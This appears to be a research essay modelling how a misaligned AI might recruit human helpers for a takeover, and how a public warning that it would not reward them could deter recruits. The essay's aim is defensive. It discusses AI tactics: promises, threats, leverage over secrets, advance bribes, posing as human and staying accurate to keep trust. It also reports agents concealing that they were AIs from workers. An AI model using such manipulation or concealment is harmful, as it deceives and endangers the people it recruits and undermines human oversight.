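An AI that treats everyone alike gives nobody a selfish reason to help, whether it kills people or spares them. If it kills everyone, R and V are both 0 in the worked example, and the technician loses about 13 points by helping. If it makes everyone five times as well off as they are now, V is 500 and the technician still loses about 13 points by helping.

The AI could offer only to spare the helper's life. How much that would be worth depends on what would happen to everyone else. Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research notes that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive. If the survivors lived as well as before, an ordinary person's prospects after a takeover would be worth 50, and a guarantee of survival would add another 50. The technician would then accept only if q were at least 0.43. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either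 relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back rather than die passively as the AIs' industry expanded. On that view the offer is worth less, because a guarantee of survival adds little if few people die and is broken if everyone does.

A warning that describes only the fate of ordinary people could therefore backfire. Suppose the AI promises the technician a life worth 120, and a campaign convinces the technician that non-helpers would get 0 rather than 20. The reward gap grows from 100 to 120, and the threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.18. A frightened recruit has more reason to want to be an exception, so the warning also has to make clear that nobody can count on being one.

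### Threats against people who refuse

A threat can create the same gap by making refusal worse. Suppose the AI says that anyone who refuses will lose T points after its victory, and the technician thinks the threat is real with probability t. The threat then adds ptT to the gain from helping. After the warning has cut q to 0.1, the technician expects to lose 7 points by helping, so a threat of 100 points would make helping the better choice again if the technician thought it had a 12% chance of being real. A warning that covered only rewards would not counter this threat.

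A threat to punish people who refuse to help has the same weakness as the promise to reward those who do, since the AI may gain nothing by carrying it out after a complete victory. The AI would also have to remember who had refused and take the trouble to treat them worse than everyone else. If it was going to kill everyone anyway, it could punish those who refused only by making them suffer more.

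An AI that still depended on human workers might punish a few people as an example to the others, just as it might reward a few. Some AIs might also value carrying out threats for its own sake. The defensible message is only that a recruit has no good reason to expect special punishment for refusing. This message could matter to more people than the one about rewards, since five of the thirty people in Clymer and colleagues' survey said a threat of later suffering would keep them from reporting an AI.

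The warning does not weaken threats that the AI can carry out today. If the AI can publish the technician's secrets tonight, refusing exposes the technician to immediate harm, regardless of how it would behave after a takeover.

### When recruits depend on one another

If the AI needs many helpers, its chance of winning (p, which has been fixed so far) depends on how many people agree to help, so each recruit has to guess what the others will do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh sees coups as coordination games, in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. On this view, a coup succeeds when its leaders convince enough officers that it will succeed.

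Suppose the AI's chance of winning is p = 0.3 + 0.6h, where h is the share of recruits who help, so it ranges from 30% with no helpers to 90% if everyone helps. The cost of helping varies across recruits and is spread evenly between 0 and 20. The reward gap R is 100, the punishment f is 20, and there is no advance payment. No single recruit noticeably changes the AI's chance of winning. A recruit helps if their cost is below pqR − (1 − p)f.

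At q = 0.4, that limit is 36h − 2. If recruits expect 20% of the group to help, the limit is 5.2 and 26% are willing. If they then expect 26% to help, 37% are willing, and the next rounds give 56%, 91% and everyone. If they start by expecting 10%, the willing share falls to 8%, then 4%, then nobody. The tipping point is an initial expectation of one eighth (12.5%), above which the willing share grows until everyone helps and below which it shrinks to zero.

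The warning removes the outcome in which everyone helps. At q = 0.1 the limit is 18h − 11, which is at most 7, so only 35% of recruits would be willing to help even if they expected everyone else to. Once they expected only 35% to help, none would be willing.

It may have done so without any visible effect, because if recruits already expected nobody to help, nobody was helping at q = 0.4 either. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) describes a similar difficulty in research on revolutions. In a model with more than one self-sustaining outcome, underlying conditions can affect how many people mobilize in one society and make no difference in another. A trial of the warning in one population might likewise find a large effect or none, depending on whether people there expected others to help. Morris and Shadmehr get a single prediction by assuming that each citizen has a slightly different private estimate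 of the regime's strength, so the sharp tipping point comes partly from assuming that all recruits see the same odds.

### Why the warning should be public

If every recruit receives the warning in a private letter and believes it, but thinks nobody else has received one, each recruit's q falls to 0.1. If they all expected everyone to help before the letter arrived, they still do, so they put the AI's chance of winning at 90%, and 35% of them agree to help. If the warning instead appears on the evening news, and recruits realize that the others have also seen and believed it, they expect much less help from others and give the AI a lower chance of winning, and nobody agrees to help.

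*Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) defines a fact as common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Its example is a march that millions of people would join, but only if a million others marched too. Telling each of them about the march separately is not enough, because each also needs to know that the others have heard. Common knowledge of a warning against joining has the opposite effect, because it gives each recruit a reason to doubt that the others will turn up.

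A public warning could deter every recruit without convincing all of them. Suppose it lowers q to 0.1 for half of the recruits and leaves it at 0.4 for the rest, and everyone knows this. If recruits start by expecting everyone to help, only 68% are willing. Once they expect 68% to help, only 53% are willing, then 43%, and the share keeps falling until nobody helps, including the people who still trust the AI. With these numbers, convincing about 39% of recruits is enough to deter them all.

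The benefit of publicity disappears if the number of helpers hardly affects the outcome. Suppose recruits could raise the AI's chances only from 55% to 65%. Before any warning, about 93% would help. A private warning that cut everyone's q to 0.1 would stop them all, even if each expected the others to help. Publicity would add nothing. An AI that needs one cable connected is closer to this case than to Chwe's march. Publicity could still help in other ways, since nobody knows in advance whom an AI will approach, and colleagues who have seen the warning may recognize a suspicious request.

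People do seem able to make the inference that a public warning relies on, which is that everyone knows everyone else has heard it. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from a hiding place. Participants then judged whether it was justified to credit the guards with beliefs about each other's beliefs, nested 18 layers deep. When the guards had seen each other, 89.5% agreed that it was, compared with 17.5% when each had watched in secret. But recruits could know that others had heard a warning without knowing whether they believed it. If a campaign were widely mocked, everyone would know that everyone had heard it, and recruits might conclude that the others had ignored it.

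There is less field evidence that publicity changes behavior. Chwe describes an experiment Eric Arias ran in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, using an audio soap opera that opposed violence against women. Hearing it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting significantly changed people's attitudes, but hearing it on a CD at home did not.

A much larger trial separated the effect of a message from the effect of knowing that others had received it. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, gave about 5,200 women in 150 Kyrgyz villages one of two genuine expert estimates, either that one in ten people wanted women to be more politically active or that seven in ten did. They also told some of the women that others in their community were getting the same information. Among women who were not told this, the estimate changed beliefs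 but not attendance at community meetings. Among those who were told, attendance fell by 3.6 percentage points for women given the discouraging estimate and did not change significantly for women given the encouraging one.

The drop is encouraging for a warning meant to deter people, but its likely cause applies poorly to the technician. In follow-up surveys, Esenaliev and colleagues found signs that women stayed away because they expected neighbors to disapprove. Neighbors can see who attends a village meeting, but the technician would connect the cable in secret, so shame could be a deterrent only through the fear of being found out.

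Shadmehr describes an experiment in Hong Kong in which Cantoni and colleagues told potential protesters that others were more likely to protest. They became less likely to protest themselves, whereas a coordination game predicts they would become more likely. Shadmehr's explanation is that people who want a public goal can leave the work to others when the goal looks easy to reach. If success needs only a small share of the population, extra protesters make each person less likely to decide the outcome.

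Opportunistic helpers can't free-ride this way as easily, because the AI promises its reward only to those who help. Even so, if the AI needed only one cable connected and thirty technicians each connected one, it might have no use for most of the technicians, who might reasonably expect a smaller reward or none. Believers are more like the Hong Kong protesters, because they want the AI to win whether or not they take part. A believer who hears that the warning has deterred the opportunists might decide that their own help matters more.

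An AI that recruits in secret also has no easy way to show recruits that others support it. In *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities*, Postrel quotes Chwe's observation that people are more likely to support an authority, including an insurgent one, the more others support it, and that public rallies and ceremonies let everyone see that support. Such an AI cannot hold a rally without alerting the people who could stop it. It can tell the technician that thousands have already agreed, but the technician has only the AI's word for that.

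## Short horizons and payment in advance

The calculation so far has treated a reward after the takeover as if it were immediate, but the technician might wait years for it. People in debt or in trouble often care little about what happens that far ahead. The promise of a fortune in five years would do little to recruit them, even though they may also ignore a warning that the AI would betray them by then, so the AI would have to offer them something sooner.

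### What a distant reward is worth today

Economists model impatience by discounting, multiplying a later benefit by a factor below 1 for each year of waiting. With a yearly factor δ of 0.9, a reward of 100 points is worth 90 today if it comes in a year and about 59 if it comes in five. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) added a second factor, β, that applies once to any reward that is not immediate. A reward x that comes after t years is then worth βδᵗx today, while an immediate reward keeps its full value. A person whose β is below 1 has present bias. If β is 0.7, the reward of 100 points in five years is worth 0.7 × 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 41, today.

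Present bias can make people reverse their own plans. Someone with these factors prefers 80 points now to 100 in a year, because the later reward is worth only 63 to them today. But the same person prefers 100 points in six years to 80 in five, because β shrinks both rewards equally and the extra year reduces the value of the larger one by only a tenth.

In the worked example, the technician's effort, worry and risk of being caught in the act (5 points) all come tonight. The reward, and the punishment if the AI loses, come only after the struggle ends. The table applies β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 to everything that comes later. Its last column gives the advance payment that would make helping worthwhile for someone who is sure the AI will never pay the reward.

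| When the outcome comes | Gain at q = 0.4 | Gain at q = 0.1 | Lowest q at which helping pays | Advance payment needed at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | +11 | −7 | 0.22 | 13.0 |
| In one month | +6.1 | −6.4 | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| In five years | +1.6 | −5.8 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| In ten years | −1.1 | −5.5 | 0.47 | 7.0 |

A warning that cuts q from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the offer's value by 18 points for a technician who does not discount future rewards, but by only about 7 for one who does and expects to wait five years. But the second technician was barely tempted to begin with, so a much weaker warning would deter them. With a ten-year wait, the technician refuses even without a warning. An AI that can offer only a promise would therefore benefit from claiming that victory is a month away.

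Impatience makes a promise of later reward less attractive to the technician, but it also makes the technician easier to bribe with cash up front. The longer the wait, the more the technician discounts the later punishment, and the smaller the advance payment the AI needs to make.

### Money tonight

Suppose the AI sends the technician an advance payment worth 15 points. Even with no discounting and q at zero, the technician then gains about 2 points by helping, and so can fully believe the warning and still connect the cable.

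If each doubling of wealth is worth about 10 points, as assumed earlier, 15 points is one and a half doublings. That is a payment of about $18,000 for someone with $10,000 and about $1.8 million for someone with $1 million, so an AI with limited funds would look for recruits who have little money.

Many offers would combine cash with a promise. With an advance payment worth 5 points and no discounting, the technician gains 16 points at q = 0.4 and loses 2 at q = 0.1, so the warning still changes the technician's decision. Even if the warning doesn't stop the deal, it can force the AI to pay more up front. The technician would have helped without an advance before the warning, but at q = 0.1 the AI has to pay about 7 points' worth of money. A bank or an employer might notice a large transfer to a data center employee.

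Paying first also shifts the commitment problem to the technician, who could keep the money and leave the cable alone or call security. The AI could avoid this by paying in stages, or as soon as the cable is connected, while it still needs other people's help and has a reason to be seen paying.

Present bias creates another problem for a warning that people hear long before any offer. Suppose a technician doesn't believe the promised reward will come and expects the outcome five years after helping. A year before the offer, they consider whether they would help for an advance payment worth 9 points. They decide they would not, because the payment exceeds the immediate costs by only 4 points, while the later punishment, discounted over five years, counts for 4.7. On the night, β reduces the punishment to 3.3 but does not reduce the payment, so the technician accepts. A survey taken just after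 a campaign could therefore record sincere refusals from people who would later say yes.

### What deters people who think short-term

Criminologists have long studied a similar problem, since the reward for a crime usually comes at once and the punishment comes later, if at all. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. More precisely, the deterrent seems to be the chance of getting caught.

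David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether harsher punishment deters crime in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, using felony arrests in Florida. Offenders there face much harsher sentences from their eighteenth birthday. If long sentences deterred them strongly, offending should drop sharply on that day. Lee and McCrary estimated a fall of about 2% in the log-odds of offending, and their margin of error ruled out a fall of 11% or more.

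Severity can still have an effect when the extra punishment is enormous. Under California's three-strikes law, a third conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated that the law cut felony arrests by 17–20% among people who already had two strikes. Most of the people facing this threat were still not deterred.

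The best evidence on whether the certainty of punishment deters crime comes from police numbers. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary (2018), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, estimated that 10% more police reduces violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. Some of that reduction may come from locking offenders up rather than from deterrence.

The evidence on whether swift punishment deters people is mixed. South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety program made people arrested for drunk driving take a breath test twice a day and immediately jailed those who failed, usually for a day or two. Beau Kilmer and colleagues (2013) found that it reduced repeat drunk-driving arrests by 12% at the county level. In Hawaii, a trial of prompt, short jail stays for probationers who broke the rules cut new arrests by more than half. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) reported that a larger trial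 of the same approach at four sites on the US mainland found no significant overall reduction in reoffending.

Offenders seem to be less patient than other people. In *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior* (2016), David Åkerlund and colleagues used a survey that asked Swedish 13-year-olds whether they would prefer about $140 now or $1,400 in five years. Those who leaned toward the immediate money were significantly more likely to have a criminal record as adults. The link was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime. A child who takes the smaller sum values money in five years at no more than a tenth of the same amount today. At that rate, the technician would refuse the AI's bare promise even at q = 0.4.

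In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016), Giovanni Mastrobuoni and David Rivers studied prisoners whom Italy released early in a mass pardon. Those who reoffended had to serve the rest of their old sentence on top of any new one, and the length of that remainder varied from person to person. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used how strongly the remainder deterred people to estimate an average yearly discount factor of 0.74, which makes a reward of 100 in five years worth about 22 today.

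A technician who has passed an employer's background check may be more patient than a released prisoner, and none of these studies involved a promised reward. Still, they suggest that a campaign aimed at impatient people should also warn them about the risk of being caught immediately. For the technician who expects to wait five years and does not believe in the reward, doubling the later punishment raises the necessary advance payment from 8.3 points to 11.6. A 50% chance of being caught on the spot and immediately given the original punishment of 20 would raise it to 18.3. Alarms on the rack and colleagues who report odd requests could deter recruits more than a long prison sentence, if recruits know about them.

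### AI agents that already pay people

AI agents already offer people money for tasks, and the sums are mostly small. Mehta and Deshkumar collected ads from RentAHuman in February 2026, and 37.5% of them offered less than $10. An account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." A person may have posted any of the site's ads, including these two.

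Some agents offer more. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, an account by the team that runs an office AI called Bengt, reports that Bengt found a worker online to assemble a gym, instructed him by phone and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco shop for the AI safety startup Andon Labs, hired two full-time workers. An agent that manages a café advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

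Workers often cannot tell who the client is, though by the end of May some ads on RentAHuman labeled the client as an agent or bot. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) counted 779 task ads, of which 72 had such a label and 676 had a human label. Nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 ads came from only 20 display names. But 30.9% of all 779 ads asked workers for proof of identity. Three quarters of the agent-labeled ads involved acting in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of the human-labeled ones. YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses, partly because so few accounts posted the agent-labeled ads.

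Bengt did not tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him through a camera. Luna also did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna as explaining that disclosing this in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants".

It is unclear whether the warning would deter workers, because the evidence on what they think is anecdotal. When Bengt's team called the gym worker afterward, he had already guessed that his client was an AI because the voice on the phone sounded like a bot. He found it funny and had no complaints, saying that the booking was easy and the payment fast. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes a worse experience, that of the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers on RentAHuman. An agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials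 to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He found this off-putting, and earned nothing in two days on the site. Neither worker had any reason to think the client was misaligned, so we can't infer from their reactions how people would treat a client they knew to be dangerous.

The workers who did get paid also had better grounds to expect payment than the technician would. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their wages. RentAHuman, which now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, holds payments in escrow until the job is done. However, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so it is unclear whom an unpaid worker could sue. Still, there is a company behind the account, a platform between the two parties and a court that might hear the case,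 all of which a takeover would remove.

### Which recruits the warning can reach

The warning matters only when the AI can't pay a recruit enough in advance and so needs the recruit to believe in a later reward. For small tasks, the AI seldom needs to rely on that belief. On the scale used above, $25 is worth about 0.04 points to someone with $10,000, which is enough if the job looks harmless and takes a few minutes. Many people who take such jobs would be deceived helpers rather than opportunistic ones. Platforms that check who their clients are, and workers who turn down strange jobs, would protect against this better than any message about life after a takeover.

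The technician is a borderline case. Without discounting, a technician with $10,000 who does not expect the reward would connect the cable for a little under $15,000 paid in advance. An AI that controlled a modest bank account could afford that, but one with no money would have to rely on its promise.

The warning is most useful against requests that could ruin the recruit's life. Suppose an executive with $1 million could hand over a company's servers, and the risk of prison and disgrace amounts to a loss of 60 points. Making up for that loss would take six doublings of wealth, or an advance payment of about $63 million. An AI could hardly pay one person that much without being noticed, so it would have to promise most of the reward for later. The executive is also likely to be more patient than the offenders in the deterrence studies. That patience makes a delayed reward more tempting,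 but it also gives the executive more reason to care whether the AI would ever deliver it.

Some recruits may move from one group to the other. A person who has done ten paid errands for an AI may get an eleventh request that is much more dangerous, with payment "after we win". The warning is relevant only to the eleventh request.

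## How recruits judge betrayal, and how they deceive themselves

So far the technician has treated the AI's promise like a lottery ticket, multiplying the reward by the chance of getting it. But whoever makes a promise can choose to break it, and people may mind being cheated more than being unlucky. They may also believe a promise because they want it to be true. Experiments on trust and belief partly support and partly contradict the assumption that anyone offered a fortune will play down the risk of betrayal.

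### The trust game

Economists study trust with a two-player game. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) gives the standard rules. One player, the trustor, receives $10 and may send any part of it to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee holds $30 and could return $15, which would leave both better off. But nothing stops the trustee from keeping everything, so a trustor who expects a purely selfish partner should send nothing.

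The technician is in the trustor's position. Connecting the cable is like sending the money, and the promised fortune is the return. Trustors are more trusting than selfish reasoning would justify. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) cites a review by Johnson and Mislin, who found that people typically send about half of what they have. We can't tell from that figure why they send it. They might expect to be repaid, enjoy the gamble or want to be generous.

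### Disliking betrayal more than bad luck

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, separated the dislike of betrayal from the dislike of risk. In their experiment, the trustor could take a sure $10 for each player or let the trustee decide. The trustee could then choose $15 each, or $22 for the trustee and $8 for the trustor.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each trustor what share of trustees would have to be trustworthy for the trustor to give up a sure $10 and take the chance. If the real share in the room was at least that large, the trustee's choice decided the payoffs. Otherwise the trustor got the $10. Trustors had no reason to misstate their minimum, because their answer could not change the real share.

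Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome. For some of them, the draw also set the earnings of a second person, who was paid as in the trust game but made no choice.

| What decided the outcome | People deciding | Average minimum chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An urn, with nobody else affected | 25 | 37% |
| An urn, with a second person affected | 29 | 32% |
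| The trustee | 31 | 54% |

Someone who cared only about average winnings would have accepted any chance above (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 29%. People facing the urn wanted at least 32%, which is close to that, but people facing a trustee wanted at least 54%. If we treat dollars as a measure of satisfaction, these minimums imply that $8 felt like about $7.65 when it came from bad luck and about $4.10 when it came from a betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the extra reluctance to risk betrayal "betrayal aversion". Only nine of the 31 trustees proved trustworthy, so the caution was sensible.

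Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, found that people in six countries, including Brazil, China, Oman and the United States, generally demanded better odds to trust a person than to bet on chance. The cause is less certain. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that people might instead dislike giving up control. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that people dislike betting on human behavior because its odds are hard to judge, and found that this could explain their own results without a fear of betrayal. Both fear of betrayal and dislike of unclear odds suggest that the warning could deter recruits, because a victorious AI might betray them and the odds that it would reward them are extremely hard to judge.

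Betrayal aversion would make the technician harder to recruit than in the earlier calculation. Suppose that being cheated would hurt by 20 points, on top of the missing reward. For helping to be worthwhile, the technician would then have to believe that the probability of being rewarded is at least 0.35, up from 0.22. A warning that describes the AI's failure to reward its helpers as a betrayal, rather than a risk, might therefore deter some people without changing their estimate of the odds.

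The effect may depend on whether the recruit expects to live long enough to learn of the betrayal. Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, kept the chance of betrayal fixed and varied whether trustors could learn they had been betrayed. The possibility of finding out cut investment by about a third. A technician who imagines living for years under an AI that broke its promise will probably imagine feeling cheated, while one who imagines sudden death after the takeover may not.

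### Trusting people one expects to cheat

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found almost the opposite pattern. In their 2009 studies, participants could keep a small sum or hand it to a trustee, who would receive four times as much and could split it evenly or keep it all. On average, participants expected fewer than half of trustees to split the money. About 70% handed theirs over anyway, although in a lottery with the same payoffs they wanted a 62% chance of winning before they would gamble. They were too pessimistic about the trustees, about 80% of whom did split the money.

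Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, then told 75 Cornell students their true odds. Each student had $5 and chose separately whether to bet it on an urn and whether to hand it to a trustee. Either could turn the $5 into $10 or nothing.

| Chance of ending up with $10 | Bet on the urn | Trusted the other person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
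| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |

Worse odds cut betting on the lottery by 49 percentage points but trusting by only 16. With so few students, the 16-point drop could be due to chance, but the real effect could also be sizable. Still, the odds mattered significantly less for trust than for the lottery. If recruits respond the same way, the warning would be less effective, because it is supposed to work by lowering their estimate of the odds.

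Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that people dislike betrayal but dislike openly signaling distrust even more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors what share of a group of possible partners would have to be trustworthy before they would play, so trustors were setting terms for entering the game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's students already had a partner, and keeping the money amounted to telling that person, "I don't trust you." In another of their experiments, over 60% of trustors handed over the money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35% when they would get one only if they chose to trust.

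Someone who reads the warning at home is in much the same position as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors, while the technician who has been chatting with the AI for a month is more like a student with a partner. A survey that asked people what odds they would want before helping an AI might therefore overstate how many would refuse one they knew. Still, the students risked only $5 to spare a stranger's feelings. Many people seem unlikely to risk prison to avoid offending an AI, so the reluctance to offend probably matters more for small favors than for the cable.

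### Believing people by default

*Truth-Default Theory* (2014), by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, offers a different reason to expect recruits to overlook betrayal. Levine argues that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that conflicts with known facts or a warning from a third party. Most statements are honest, so this habit usually serves people well, but it leaves them open to the occasional liar.

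People are not much better at spotting lies when they are looking for them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Participants classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly judged 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

Levine's theory is compatible with betrayal aversion because the two apply at different moments. Players in a trust game know from the rules that the trustee can profit by cheating, whereas Levine describes people who have not yet thought of that possibility. The warning could prompt such a recruit to ask what would happen if the AI broke its promise. It would not have to teach recruits to spot a lying AI, which most people probably could not do.

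An offer of a fortune "after we win" contains several triggers for suspicion, including secrecy and an obvious motive to lie. The truth default, people's tendency to believe what they are told, is more dangerous earlier, when an AI asks for a harmless favor and gives a plausible reason.

### Betrayal by a machine

People may not fear betrayal by a machine the way they fear betrayal by a person. In *Trust in humans and robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) had people play trust games with robots programmed to copy the choices humans had made in similar situations. People invested about as much in the robots as in humans, but felt different social emotions about the outcomes.

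Two other studies found that people trusted machines more than humans. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) also used a machine that reproduced human choices, so trustors faced the same odds with either partner. They trusted the humans less, even after adjustments for their beliefs and their attitudes to unclear odds. Software that reads emotions from faces detected more anger when trustors were deciding about humans. *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo and colleagues, 2025) gave participants either a human or an algorithmic adviser in an experimental financial market, with the same risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made participants less willing to rely on the human, which cost them 20% of their later earnings, but they showed no such aversion to the algorithm.

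If those findings carried over, the technician would lose the extra protection that betrayal aversion gives. But *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a much larger experiment, in which 2,905 people played five games. In the trust game, 74% trusted a human partner, but only 62% did when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the partner. When players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did toward people.

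The results are compatible if betrayal by a machine hurts people less but seems more likely to them. In the experiments where machines copied human behavior, the odds of being cheated were the same as with humans, so the experiments isolate how much a betrayal would hurt, and it seems to hurt less when a machine does it. Dvorak and colleagues left participants to guess how ChatGPT would behave, and the participants rated it as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people. Recruits might therefore be less afraid of being hurt by an AI but doubt more that it will reward them, and the warning can add to that doubt.

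No machine in these experiments stood to gain by cheating. Dvorak and colleagues' ChatGPT played for a human partner, who received the money, and the robots and algorithms had no wishes. A misaligned AI that got someone to connect a cable by making a promise, and then broke that promise, would be much closer to a human traitor. People might resent it as they would a person, especially after months of friendly conversation, but nobody appears to have tested this.

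Experience with today's models may also mislead people about what a victorious AI would do. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that language models returned 23% to 32% in a trust game, while people returned 17%. A campaign that had people play this game against a current model to show them that AIs cheat might instead show them a partner more generous than a typical person. But the models had not won anything, and returning points in a game requires giving up almost nothing.

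People appear to place high trust in what AIs say at first, and to trust it less only when they learn that an AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. In an experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants followed the AIs 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

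Jones and colleagues' participants received advice about a physics puzzle rather than a promise of wealth, and they had no reason to think the assistant was hostile. But the technician would get no feedback on how the AI treats its helpers after a victory until it was too late to use it. The technician would get feedback on the AI's other statements, so an AI that was careful to be accurate about everyday matters could keep the technician's trust high.

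Whether the recruit knows that the recruiter is an AI also matters. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments with 492 participants that an AI created more closeness than a human partner only when it was labelled as human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a much smaller study, 22 people chatted for a week with a person and with a language model posing as one, and came to trust the model more than the person. A recruit who expects a reward from a victorious AI must know that the offer comes from an AI, so the AI would lose this advantage by making its bargain explicit. It could keep the advantage by posing as a human, but the recruit would then be a deceived helper, whom the warning does not reach.

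### Hope, fear and what people see

A recruit who understands the warning may still avoid believing it through wishful thinking, which means believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. The experimental evidence for wishful thinking is surprisingly weak when people hope to gain something, such as the fortune a recruit is promised, but much stronger when they are afraid of losing something.

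*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fear distorts people's beliefs in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants in Amsterdam briefly saw a striped pattern and reported whether it tilted left or right. One of the two directions, which varied between blocks of trials, carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. The shock depended on the actual pattern, not the answer, so participants could not avoid it, but they could earn money for a correct answer. If fear distorted their beliefs, they would more often miss the pattern that threatened a shock.

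Participants were right less often when the pattern was threatening (about 69% of the time) than when it was safe (about 72%). Engelmann and colleagues then replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task.

| What participants could lose or gain | Participants | Accuracy on comforting patterns minus accuracy on unwelcome ones |
|---|---|---|
| An electric shock | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Money, judging one tilted pattern | 221 | 16.5 points |
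| Money, judging a series of eight patterns | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Money, judging whether most dots were red or blue | 407 | 8.5 points |
| Money, with outcomes presented as losses | 300 | about 14 points |
| Money, with the same outcomes presented as gains | 300 | about −5 points |

The difference averaged 8.3 points across all participants in the first four experiments. The last two rows are the most relevant to the AI's offer. Participants either started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever the bad pattern appeared, or started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the good one did. The possible earnings were the same. People facing losses were biased toward the answer they wanted, while people facing gains leaned slightly toward the unwelcome one.

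The pessimism about gains may be a form of insurance, because someone who reports no gain can still earn the accuracy bonus if that turns out to be right. The effect was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits that explanation. Hope can also bias judgment outside the laboratory. Engelmann and colleagues cite Simmons and Massey (2012), who found that football fans remained too optimistic about their own team even when an accurate forecast could earn them up to $50.

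On this evidence, a comfortable technician who would merely enjoy being rich may not exaggerate the chance of payment. Someone who is deep in debt, has a sick child or believes that an AI takeover is coming would find it reassuring to believe the AI's promise, because it offers relief from something they fear. A campaign that terrified people about life after a takeover could therefore backfire by making them more likely to believe that the AI would keep its word.

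Fear could also make helping the AI less attractive, because a frightened person can find the same comfort in deciding that the AI will never win. Nobody has tested which of the two beliefs a frightened person would adopt, and it may depend on which one the AI encourages.

### Trading accuracy for comfort

Engelmann and colleagues explain wishful thinking with a model that combines ideas from Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) and from Bénabou and Tirole (2002). A person first forms the belief that the evidence supports and then shifts it toward a more comfortable one. The comfort begins at once, but a false belief can lead to harmful mistakes, and believing something that the evidence contradicts takes some mental effort.

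The model carries over to the technician with a few changes. Let e be the chance of payment that the evidence supports, and b the chance that the technician comes to believe in. Let h be the comfort of being certain of the reward instead of certain of getting nothing. M measures how costly it is to be wrong, and λ how hard the evidence makes it to fool oneself. The technician settles on the b that maximizes

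hb − ½M(b − e)² − λ(b − e)²

The comfort rises steadily with b, while the two costs start at zero and grow with the square of the distortion. A very small distortion therefore costs almost nothing, and the technician always indulges in some. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best belief:

b = e + h/(M + 2λ)

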